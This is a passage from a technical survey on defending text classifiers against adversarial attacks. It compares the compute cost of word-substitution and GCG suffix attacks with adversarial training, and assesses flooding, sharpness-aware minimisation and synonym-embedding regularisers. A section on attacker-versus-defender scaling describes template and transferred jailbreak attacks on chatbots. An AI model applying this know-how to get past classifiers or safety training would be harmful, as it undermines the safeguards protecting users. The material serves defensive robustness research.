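A word-substitution attack mostly uses forward passes. Each takes about a third as much compute as a training pass, but the attack needs many of them. When Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler against an ordinary BERT, it averaged 112 queries for an SST-2 sentence, 372 for an AG News item and 1,533 for an IMDB review. Those queries take as much compute as about 37, 124 and 511 training passes, compared with six for five-step PGD. Yoo and Qi report that some search algorithms need tens of thousands of forward passes for a single example.

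A2T is faster than TextFooler because it uses gradient-based ranking, a shorter list of candidates and a smaller sentence-comparison model. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, Yoo and Qi found that TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with A2T's ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988. The ranking roughly halved the time, and the other changes cut the remaining time by about a third. Altinisik and colleagues also found that A2T needed about six seconds per example.

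Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews and wanted 4,000 successful attacks before each adversarial epoch. If the attack succeeds 43% of the time, as it did on test reviews against an ordinary BERT, it must process about 9,300 reviews, which would take 15 to 16 hours at six seconds per review. As the classifier becomes more robust, more attacks fail, and a failed attack takes time without producing an example. At the 13% success rate that A2T had after training, attacking all 20,000 reviews would take 33 hours and yield only about 2,500 examples. A trainer can divide the work among several graphics cards, but the total compute stays the same. One-off augmentation takes much less compute because it runs the attack only once.

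### Measured running times

Liu and colleagues timed one epoch of BERT training on a single graphics card, using five steps for every adversarial method. The table gives each time in seconds and, in brackets, as a multiple of the time for ordinary fine-tuning. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. InfoBERT adds two penalties from information theory.

| Method | SST-2 | QNLI | IMDB |
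|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 260 | 1,193 | 1,059 |
| Flooding | 272 (1.0) | 1,222 (1.0) | 1,087 (1.0) |
| TAVAT | 967 (3.7) | 4,105 (3.4) | 4,609 (4.4) |
| FreeLB | 1,041 (4.0) | 4,340 (3.6) | 4,457 (4.2) |
| PGD | 1,305 (5.0) | 5,571 (4.7) | 5,664 (5.3) |
| InfoBERT | 2,174 (8.4) | 12,077 (10.1) | 19,279 (18.2) |

FreeLB and PGD make five and six passes per batch, but took slightly less than five and six times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. One likely reason is that some work, such as loading the texts and updating the weights, happens only once per batch. If that work takes 51 seconds of an SST-2 epoch and each pass adds 209 seconds, ordinary fine-tuning takes 260 seconds and PGD takes 1,305, matching the measured times. By the same calculation, FreeLB should take 1,096 seconds, which is within about 5% of its measured time.

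Liu and colleagues needed a little over an hour and a half to train for one epoch on IMDB with PGD, and Yang and colleagues report about two hours on a different GPU. At those rates, ten epochs would take 16 to 20 hours, compared with three hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

Wang and Lin timed RoBERTa on a newer GPU. Their figures are multiples of ordinary fine-tuning time. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SIQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations.

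| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Raised temperature | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Raised temperature, adjusted for each text | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The two studies agree that example-free regularisers add little training time per run, but they agree less about adversarial training. Wang and Lin also list five steps as their default, so PGD should take about 1.2 times as long as FreeLB, but it took 2.4 times as long on SST-2 and 3.3 times as long on MRPC. Six passes also can't explain a tenfold slowdown, so differences in the software probably affect these times as much as the algorithms do.

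### Taking fewer steps

Yang and colleagues argue that most of PGD's steps are unnecessary for text. They compared the shifts produced by one step and by several steps on 1,000 IMDB reviews. More than 90% of the numbers in the two shifts had the same sign, whereas about half would match if the shifts were unrelated. The signs also matched for 77% to 97% of the numbers when they compared shifts for the same review in successive epochs.

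Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), therefore takes a single step, starting in the direction of the previous epoch's shift. FAT needs two passes per text and five-step PGD needs six, so 30 epochs of FAT take the same compute as ten epochs of PGD. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent, on 800 test texts from each dataset.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
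| Ordinary, 10 epochs | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |
| FAT, new shift every third epoch | 64.0 | 60.1 | 45.8 |

The last version reuses each shift for three epochs and takes two-thirds as long as FAT. FAT got much better results than PGD from the same compute, but the comparison doesn't show why. Yang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from Liu and colleagues, who trained for only ten epochs, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

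Single-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, but that doesn't seem to have happened with FAT. Under GBDA, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients to choose words, accuracy on IMDB was 46.8% after FAT and 0.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Adversarial training can take much longer than ordinary training even when few weights are trained, because the search for an adversarial shift still has to run through the whole model. Prefix-tuning, for example, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a short series of vectors placed in front of the text. In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022), adversarial prefix-tuning completed 20 epochs in the time that ordinary prefix-tuning took for 100.

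### The cost of tuning

Both running-time tables give the time for one training run with settings already chosen. Liu and colleagues searched for plain flooding's flood level in steps of 0.01 and found that a slight change could greatly affect robustness. On SST-2, trying five flood levels takes longer than training once with PGD, and trying 20 takes as long as four PGD runs. Liu and colleagues designed Flooding-X partly to narrow this search.

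Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing and three learning rates. If they tested every combination, their 15 runs took 16.5 times the compute of one ordinary run on SST-2. They left FreeLB's own settings at their defaults, so trying three learning rates took the compute of 7.8 ordinary runs. By this count, label smoothing took more compute than FreeLB. Raising the temperature took the least, equal to 3.3 ordinary runs, because they fixed the temperature at 10.

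Adversarial training has its own settings to tune, including the number of steps, their size and the limit on the shift. Yang and colleagues tried seven shift lengths for FAT and found that accuracy under TextFooler peaked at 0.2 and fell considerably at larger values. At Wang and Lin's SST-2 rate, a similar search with PGD would take as much computation as about 44 ordinary runs. Tuning the two families equally thoroughly therefore multiplies the difference in computation between them.

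Choosing the most robust setting also means attacking every candidate classifier. SST-2 has 872 validation sentences, and at 112 queries per sentence, one TextFooler test takes about as much compute as 4.7 epochs of fine-tuning on the 6,920 training sentences. Wang and Lin fine-tuned for only four epochs, so the test would take more compute than the training. They avoided this test by choosing the learning rate with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation texts, which may not give the most robust classifier.

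### Adversarial training at scale

Howe and colleagues studied how these costs change with the size of the classifier. They used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and replaced each model's output layer with one that gives class scores. The classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion weights. They adversarially trained Pythia models with up to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion.

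Four of their six tasks use ordinary language: detecting spam, judging IMDB reviews, deciding which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful and, in a separate task, which is more harmless. The other two are artificial: checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. Adversarial training proceeded in rounds after ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 examples.

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, using the current weights, and add the results to a pool.
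2. Draw up to 800 examples from the pool and enough unaltered ones to make 1,000. Once the pool is large enough to allow a choice, favour recent examples and those with a high loss.
3. Train on the 1,000 examples, save the weights and return to step 1.

This procedure keeps using old altered texts, whereas A2T discards its altered texts after each epoch. The attack grew from 8 iterations in the early rounds to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength would rarely succeed against the later classifiers. The smallest models were trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to make their compute use more similar.

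Most of the compute goes into the attack. GCG computes one gradient per iteration and then tests 128 altered versions of its ten-token suffix. The formula in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives 64 × 129 = 8,256 forward passes and 64 backward passes per example for an attack with 64 iterations. If every pass processed the full text, this would equal about 2,800 training passes. The actual compute is lower because a program can store the model's computations for the unchanged text before the suffix and reuse them.

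In experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate of a 128-iteration GCG attack from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. This attack was twice as strong as any used in training. In the settings they followed for longer, further rounds brought the success rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

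Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total compute. A model with ten times as many weights uses ten times as much compute per round, so it matches the smaller model's total only if it needs a tenth of the rounds. The larger models did not reduce the number of rounds by that much. A large model that started more robust than a small one kept its lead during training but did not extend it.

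### Weaker attacks and other positions

The protection carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time without using the classifier's gradients. At every model size, resistance to BEAST rose roughly in proportion to resistance to GCG.

Training on a weak attack helped less against a strong one. Howe and colleagues also trained Pythia models on suffixes of random tokens, which take much less compute to produce than GCG's. This lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. The researchers suspect that small models learn something simple about unexpected suffixes that larger models have already learned.

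The position of the added tokens mattered more. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of the protection they had gained against suffixes on the spam task, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When GCG put the tokens at the front, no model was reliably protected. Perhaps the classifiers had partly learned to discount the end of a text, which would help a little against tokens near the end but not against tokens at the front. The prefix result comes from one training run per model, because changing the front of a text prevents the program from reusing stored work, so the attack needs much more computation.

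### Attacker against defender

An attacker with more compute can run more iterations. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rise smoothly with compute, and they describe the relationship as

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are constants for each model and attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, an attacker with a 2% success rate would reach about 4% with four times the compute and 17% with a hundred times.

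To compare the two sides, they asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie close to a straight line, which means that

attack compute needed = c · (defence compute)ˢ

The exponent s is the slope of the line. Suppose s is 0.5 and one unit of defence forces the attacker to spend one unit.

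| Defence compute | Attack compute needed for 2% success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 8 |

If both sides use four times as much compute, the attacker has twice what it needs for a 2% success rate, so the rate rises. With a slope of 1, the rate would stay at 2%. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied, and the slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

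A slope compares rates of growth, not the total compute each side uses. The defender runs adversarial training once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for every text. The estimates are also rough, because 2% of a 500-example test set is only about ten texts.

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about size. Larger models had a higher line (a larger c in the formula), so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. If this continues, they argue, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Part of the increase arises because each query to a larger model takes more compute. The defender also needs this extra compute whenever the classifier processes an ordinary text, but the calculation leaves it out.

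An attacker may also be able to avoid the extra computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the compute needed to make chatbots answer harmful requests, using ten models from three families. Larger models resisted gradient-based attacks better, but size made little difference to low-compute attacks that use ready-made templates. Gradient-based attacks prepared on one model could also work on another, so an attacker could run the compute-heavy search on a substitute model. These results are for chatbots, but template attacks and transferred attacks could also weaken the case for relying on large classifiers.

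### Cheaper training for large classifiers

Howe and colleagues suggest that a more efficient attack during training might improve the defender's position relative to the attacker. Continuous shifts are the obvious candidates. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes them as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for tokens. Latent adversarial training applies PGD to the vectors in one of the model's middle layers instead of to the embeddings.

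*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on IMDB. The table shows the compute for one training step, in trillions of operations, and then GCG's success rate against the classifier after adversarial training. Before adversarial training, that rate was at least 97%.

| Training | Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
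|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with a pool of examples | 162; 19% | 331; 35% | 3,750; 58% |
| Shifted embeddings | 32; 19% | 76; 35% | 185; 8% |
| Shifted middle layer | 29; 14% | 66; 10% | 167; 2% |
| He and colleagues' method | 20; 33% | 39; 26% | 140; 15% |

Shifting a middle layer took between a fifth and a twentieth of the compute of the GCG method and gave a more robust classifier each time. He and colleagues acknowledge that the GCG method might have caught up with more rounds, but each round takes a lot of compute. The results suggest that a defender can get much more robustness for the same compute than Howe and colleagues did. They don't show whether the slope would also improve, which would require testing each method after several amounts of training.

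Even in latent training, an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of the compute. He et al. reduce this by searching for the shift on a smaller copy of the model. To make the copy, they multiply each feed-forward neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, add up the products for each neuron, and remove the quarter of the neurons with the smallest totals. They then apply the shift to the full model and train only a correction to one layer. The correction has at most 0.02% as many weights as the full model.

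Together, the two changes cut compute by an average of 30% and peak memory by 57% to 74%, but GCG succeeded more often against all three models. Its success rate depended heavily on which neurons were removed from the copy. On the Pythia model, the rate was 26% when the search used the full model, 33% when the copy lacked the least important quarter of the neurons, and 95% when it lacked a random quarter. Removing the least important half raised the rate to 89%, because the shifts that the copy produced then had little effect on the full model.

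## Do regularisers that need no adversarial examples make a classifier robust?

Regularisers that need no adversarial examples can make a text classifier harder to attack, but researchers disagree about how much. One team found that flooding more than tripled BERT's accuracy under attack, while two others found little or no benefit. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights in flat regions of the loss surface, helped in one small test on text. Regularisers that make a classifier less sensitive to synonyms have produced the largest gains, but mostly on older networks and against attackers who choose from a known list of synonyms.

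### How flooding works

Ishida and colleagues introduced flooding in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data. It keeps the training loss J from falling towards zero by replacing it with

|J − b| + b

where b is the flood level. When J is above b, the formula equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J is below b, it equals 2b − J, so the optimiser can only lower it by raising J. With a flood level of 0.10, a batch with a loss of 0.15 gets an ordinary downhill step. A batch with a loss of 0.06 has a flooded loss of 0.14 and gets an uphill step. The training loss therefore ends up hovering around b.

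Flooding constrains only the average loss of a batch, so the classifier can still be very confident about most of the texts in it. A batch of 32 texts averages a loss of 0.10 if every text has that loss, in which case the classifier gives each correct label a probability of about 90%. The batch also averages 0.10 if 31 of the texts have almost no loss and one has a loss of 3.2.

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why hovering might make a classifier robust. Let g(θ) be the gradient of J with respect to the weights θ, and η the step size. Suppose training takes one step down and then one step up.

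1. The downhill step gives θ′ = θ − η · g(θ).
2. The uphill step gives θ″ = θ′ + η · g(θ′), which is θ − η · [g(θ) − g(θ′)].
3. Over a short step, the gradient changes by the curvature times the distance moved, so g(θ′) ≈ g(θ) − η · H · g(θ), where H is the Hessian of the weight surface.
4. Substituting this gives θ″ ≈ θ − η² · H · g(θ).
5. H · g(θ) is half the gradient of ‖g(θ)‖², so θ″ ≈ θ − (η²/2) · ∇‖g(θ)‖².

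A downhill step followed by an uphill step acts like one step of gradient descent on the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, with a step size of η²/2. Flooding should therefore drift towards weights where the loss surface is less steep. For example, if the loss for a single weight is J = 2θ², its gradient is 4θ. Starting from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the downhill step leads to 0.6. The gradient there is only 2.4, so the uphill step leads back only to 0.84.

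This drift is slow. In a direction with curvature λ, the pair of steps moves the weights ηλ times as far as one ordinary step, where η is the step size. With a curvature of 100 and a step size of 0.00002, a common choice for BERT, the pair moves the weights 0.2% as far as an ordinary step.

The derivation also assumes that both steps use the same loss, but consecutive batches contain different texts, so their gradients do not cancel. The difference between the two gradients can easily be larger than the small term that the derivation keeps. This difference doesn't entirely average out over many batches, because flooding lowers the loss on batches where it is high and raises it on batches where it is low. Flooding may therefore do as much to even out the loss between batches as to flatten the loss surface. A loss surface that is flatter with respect to the weights also doesn't guarantee robustness,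 since rescaling the weights can flatten it without changing any predictions.

### Choosing the flood level

A high flood level stops the classifier from learning the task, and a very low one has almost no effect. Liu and colleagues assume that the best level is the training loss just before the classifier starts to overfit. Flooding-X, their version of flooding, uses a measure they call gradient accordance to estimate that point.

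The measure is based on how learning from one text affects the loss on another. If g₁ and g₂ are the weight gradients for two texts, a small step that lowers the loss on the first text changes the loss on the second by about

−η · (g₁ · g₂)

Suppose g₁ is (3, 1) and the step size is 0.01. If g₂ is (1, 2), the dot product is 5 and the loss on the second text falls by 0.05. If g₂ is (−1, 2), the dot product is −1 and the loss rises by 0.01.

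Comparing every pair of texts would take too much computation, so Flooding-X compares batches.

1. Divide each batch into groups by class.
2. For two batches, take the gradient for one class in the first batch and the gradient for a different class in the second, and compute the cosine of the angle between them. Average this over all pairs of different classes.
3. Average the result over the pairs of batches in an epoch, or in part of one.

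A positive value means that what the classifier learns from one batch tends to help with the others. Liu and colleagues interpret a negative value as indicating overfitting, and they take the flood level from the training loss around the point where the sign changes. However, they describe their plot the opposite way, with values above zero indicating overfitting and a change from negative to positive just before the test loss rises. Someone reimplementing the method therefore can't be sure which change of sign to look for.

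The measure also gives only a range of flood levels, because checking it after every batch would be too slow. On QNLI, the measure changed only slightly during training, which made it hard to tell when overfitting began.

### The dispute over flooding

Liu and colleagues trained BERT for ten epochs on five datasets and attacked the final version. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler attack, in per cent. The third column shows the best adversarial training result for each dataset, out of PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT. Liu and colleagues give no TAVAT result for QNLI or MRPC.

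| Dataset | Ordinary | Best adversarial training | Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 10.8 | 19.6 | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| IMDB | 24.5 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| AG News | 20.5 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 42.4 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 24.8 | 27.9 |
| MRPC | 6.4 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 19.9 |

Flooding-X beat every adversarial training method on four of the five datasets and came within 0.2 points of the best one on the fifth. It also helped against other attacks, raising accuracy on SST-2 from 8.8% to 27.7% under BERT-Attack and from 41.3% to 51.7% under TextBugger. Clean accuracy did not fall on any dataset. If these results hold generally, the usual embedding-space adversarial training is hardly worth the extra computation.

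Zhu and Rao (2023) got a very different result in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained BERT on SST-2 with flooding alone and attacked it with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack was 7.00% without flooding, and 4.93%, 7.49% and 4.13% at flood levels of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05. At the best level, the model classified about four more of the 872 sentences correctly than it did without flooding, which could easily be chance. They concluded that flooding does not make a classifier robust by itself.

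Wang and Lin tested Flooding-X on four models. The table shows the accuracy of three of them under TextFooler, first with ordinary training and then with Flooding-X. In SciTail, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.6 → 11.6 | 7.8 → 5.4 | 8.6 → 7.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.9 → 5.4 | 6.8 → 7.8 | 9.9 → 6.7 |
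| MRPC | 2.3 → 7.5 | 6.1 → 4.8 | 3.0 → 3.3 |
| SciTail | 44.5 → 49.6 | 42.8 → 43.3 | 47.0 → 46.3 |

With Flooding-X, BERT gained on all four datasets, by 4.2 points on average, and on SST-2 it did better than with PGD, FreeLB or TAVAT. Wang and Lin's statement that Flooding-X consistently does worse than other defences is therefore too harsh for BERT. RoBERTa and DeBERTa gained nothing on average, and DeBERTa lost 7.9 points on SST-2 under TextBugger. BGE-M3, which is newer and larger than the other three models, lost 2.1 points under TextFooler on SST-2 and 0.9 on Rotten Tomatoes, stayed the same on MRPC and gained about 4 on SciTail.

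They suggest that flooding stops the classifier from minimising its adversarial loss and from learning fine distinctions between classes. The first reason cannot apply here, because training with flooding alone involves no adversarial loss. The second is possible, but it doesn't explain why BERT gained.

The three teams trained and tested BERT on SST-2 in different ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and Rao | Wang and Lin |
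|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | About 67,000 | 67,349, with a tenth held out | 6,920 |
| Epochs | 10 | Not stated for these runs | 4 |
| Flood level | From gradient accordance | 0.0125, 0.025 or 0.05 | From Flooding-X |
| Items attacked | About 1,800 | 872 | 1,821 |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, ordinary training | 10.8% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, with flooding | 34.9% | 4.1% to 7.5% | 11.6% |

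The attack is unlikely to be the cause, because all three teams used the TextAttack library's implementation of TextFooler and their results for ordinary training differ by only about four points.

The length of training is a more plausible explanation. Flooding has no effect until a batch's loss falls below the flood level. Liu and colleagues trained for ten epochs, and accuracy under attack began to climb steeply at the seventh, when the loss of most batches was falling below the flood level. Wang and Lin trained for only four epochs on a dataset a tenth of the size, so their classifier processed about 28,000 training items, compared with 670,000 for Liu and colleagues, and may have spent little time at the flood level. However, Liu and colleagues say that flooding works better on small datasets because a network memorises them sooner, and by that reasoning Wang and Lin's smaller dataset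 should have helped.

The amount of data can't explain Zhu and Rao's result, since they used nearly the same training set as Liu and colleagues. They may have trained for fewer epochs or missed the right flood level. They tried only three levels, each double the previous one, and robustness can depend heavily on the exact level. But a defence that works only within a narrow range of levels would be hard to rely on, especially for someone who chooses the level without running attacks.

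One detail also suggests that the original results are fragile. Plain flooding and Flooding-X use the same objective and differ only in how the trainer picks the level. Liu and colleagues searched over levels for plain flooding and reported the best result, which on SST-2 was still 8.5 points below that of Flooding-X. The choice of test sentences could explain a gap of two or three points, but not one that large. Either the best level lay between two of the levels they tried, or training runs with nearly identical settings can produce classifiers with very different robustness.

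Flooding alone probably improves BERT's accuracy under attack by a few points and does not improve RoBERTa's or DeBERTa's. Repeating the ten-epoch experiment with several random seeds would show whether its much larger gain is real.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If a flat weight surface does make a classifier robust, it makes sense to aim for one directly. Foret and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020 for this purpose, although they wanted better accuracy on new data and not robustness. Its objective is to

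minimise over θ: maximum over v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of [ average of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

Here v is a shift of the weights and ρ is its greatest allowed length. The trainer approximates the maximum with one gradient step.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights.
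4. Go back to the original weights and update them with this second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimization takes two training passes per batch. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, used only a quarter of each batch for the first pass, which made training about 25% slower instead of twice as slow.

SAM uses the min-max objective of adversarial training but perturbs the weights instead of the input. For a small perturbation, adversarial training adds roughly ε times the length of the input gradient to the loss, and SAM similarly adds ρ times the length of the weight gradient. Flooding is also supposed to shrink the weight gradient, according to the derivation by Liu and colleagues. It would do so only indirectly and only near the flood level, whereas SAM penalises the gradient at every step.

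Adversarial training finds a separate shift for every text, while SAM normally uses one shift of the weights for a whole batch. SAM computes that shift from the average gradient, in which the gradients of individual texts can cancel out. A classifier can therefore have a low SAM loss while the loss on some texts is still steep.

*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues, as Walter and colleagues do, that resistance to weight shifts should bring some resistance to input shifts. In a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, an input shift δ adds Wδ to the output and a weight shift V adds Vx. Later layers trained to tolerate Vx should also tolerate some values of Wδ.

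However, the protection may be very weak. The two-weight classifier with weights (3, 4) has a margin of 2 on the text with embedding (0.4, 0.2). A weight shift of length 0.05 can lower the margin by at most 0.05 times the length of the embedding, or 0.022. An input shift of the same length can lower it by 0.05 times the length of the weights, or 0.25, about eleven times as much. Training this classifier to withstand the weight shift would therefore prepare it only for input shifts of length up to about 0.0045.

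### The argument from robust features

Zhang and colleagues also give a more formal argument, using an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and a small shift can't change its sign. The other n features are weak. Each is a random number with mean μy and standard deviation 1, where μ is small. Together the weak features can be very informative, but an attacker can cancel their evidence by shifting each one slightly.

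A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues measure its reliance on the strong feature by dividing that feature's weight by the sum of the weights on the weak ones. For the most accurate classifier, this ratio is

R = ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2nμ)

Adversarial training lets the attacker move each feature by up to ε, which reduces the average of the weak features from μ to μ − ε. They become less useful, and the ratio rises to

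R · μ / (μ − ε)

For SAM with a small weight shift of size ρ, Zhang and colleagues estimate the ratio as

R · (1 + ⅔ρ²)

Adversarial training and SAM both make the classifier rely more on the strong feature, but adversarial training has a much larger effect at the same shift. When p is 0.9, μ is 0.1 and n is 100, the ratio R is 0.11. Adversarial training with a shift of 0.05 doubles R to 0.22. SAM with the same shift raises R by less than 0.2%, which adversarial training would achieve with a shift of 0.00017. The theory predicts that SAM helps, but it can't explain a large gain at a small ρ.

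The size of a weight shift also has no fixed meaning in this model, because multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every prediction the same. Wei, Zhu and Zhang avoided this problem in an earlier version of the argument by fixing the weights on the weak features at 1 (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, 2023).

The model fits text less well than images because it assumes that the attacker can only shift the evidence slightly and so can't overturn the strong feature. TextFooler does almost the opposite, since it replaces the most important words first. If a film review's strongest evidence is the word "riveting", an attacker can remove it with a single swap.

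### SAM on text

Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment on text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes for three epochs, with ρ = 0.05 for SAM. For comparison, they trained other versions on data that included adversarial examples from one attack. They then ran two word-swapping attacks, PSO and IGA. IGA is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates altered texts. All figures are percentages.

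| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success rate | IGA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 84.6 | 17.1 | 74.5 |
| On PSO examples | 83.8 | 16.9 | 86.8 |
| On IGA examples | 84.0 | 22.1 | 71.7 |
| On TextFooler examples | 83.6 | 21.1 | 72.9 |

SAM raised accuracy under attack from about 65% to 70% for PSO and from 13% to 22% for IGA, without lowering clean accuracy. Training on an attack's own examples worked slightly better against that attack, but only SAM helped substantially against both.

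In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the three adversarially trained versions were more robust on average than the ordinarily trained classifier, with attack success rates 2.7 points lower under PSO and 7 points lower under IGA. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial training harms robustness overall, because those rates were higher than SAM's, by 2.9 points under PSO and 2.6 points under IGA. The only adversarial training they compared was one-off augmentation, the simplest kind of text-space training.

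The PSO attack seems to have been unusually weak. It fooled the ordinary DistilBERT on 23% of texts, whereas Yoo and Qi's PSO attack fooled an ordinary BERT on 82% of texts from the same dataset. Results for TextFooler would be more informative, but Zhang and colleagues used it only to generate training examples. Results from one small model on one dataset can't establish that SAM is a reliable defence for text.

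The evidence that SAM improves accuracy on unaltered text is much better. Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a family of models that produce their answers as text, on several collections of language tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult comprehension tests, SAM raised the average score of the 250-million-weight model from 75.3 to 78.5 and that of the 3-billion-weight model from 87.2 to 89.1. The benefit was often larger when they had less labelled data. On film-review sentences the effect was small, from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.6. They ran each experiment once and did not test any attacks.

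### SAM on images

Zhang and colleagues worked mostly on images, where the gains were larger. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The attack could change an image by a total length of up to 32/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
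| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8 | 30.1 |
| Adversarial, shifts up to 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, shifts up to 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM more than doubled accuracy under attack and also improved clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend it as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. They stress that adversarial training greatly reduces clean accuracy, but much of that loss comes from training against shifts four times as long as those in the test. When trained on shifts half as long as those in the test, the adversarially trained classifier lost only 2.2 points of clean accuracy and was still almost twice as robust as the one trained with SAM.

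The gain from SAM also depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 43.6% for one convolutional network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider one and from 21.3% to 24.2% for a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to BERT's.

Stronger attacks overcame most of the protection from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Wei and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 classifiers by changing every pixel by up to 1/255, and accuracy was 13.6% with ordinary training and 28.3% with SAM. When they doubled the limit to 2/255, accuracy fell to 1.7% and 6.5% respectively. A classifier adversarially trained with shifts of 1/255 scored 60.4% at the lower limit and 46.6% at the higher one. These results fit the view that SAM protects against very small shifts, but a word swap usually moves an embedding much further.

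### Pulling synonyms together

Flooding and SAM use no information about how an attacker might change a text. Other regularisers also need no adversarial examples, but are designed specifically to counter synonym swaps.

Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, start from the observation that a swap can do harm only if the two words have different embeddings. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), moves each word's embedding closer to those of its synonyms and away from those of other words. For a word w, it adds the penalty

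(average distance to synonyms) − (average of min(distance to another word, α)) + α

The other words are a random sample from the vocabulary. Because of the limit α, moving a word further away no longer lowers the penalty once the word is far enough away. Without this limit, training could keep lowering the penalty by pushing unrelated words apart and never bring the synonyms together.

In the four-word vocabulary from the worked example of PGD, "good" is 0.63 from "great", 0.81 from "decent" and 1.50 from "bad". If "bad" is the sampled word and α is 2, the penalty is 0.72 − 1.50 + 2 = 1.22. Training can lower the penalty by moving "great" and "decent" towards "good", or by moving "bad" away until it is 2 from "good".

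The full objective is the cross-entropy loss plus the average penalty over the words in the text. Replacing words with synonyms can produce an enormous number of versions of a text, but FTML only compares each word with its own synonyms. If each word's embedding is close to those of its synonyms, all these versions produce nearly the same input to the rest of the network.

Yang and colleagues define a word's synonyms as its eight nearest neighbours at most, all within a distance of 0.5 in the adjusted word vectors that TextFooler also uses. The penalty acts only on the word embeddings, so it works with any network that has them. To apply it to BERT, they first had to modify the model's vocabulary.

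### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, leave the distances between words alone and make the network respond less to any change in its input. They use a growth bound matrix M, which has one entry for every pair of an output i and an input number j. The entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how fast that output can change as that input number changes, at any point in the allowed region:

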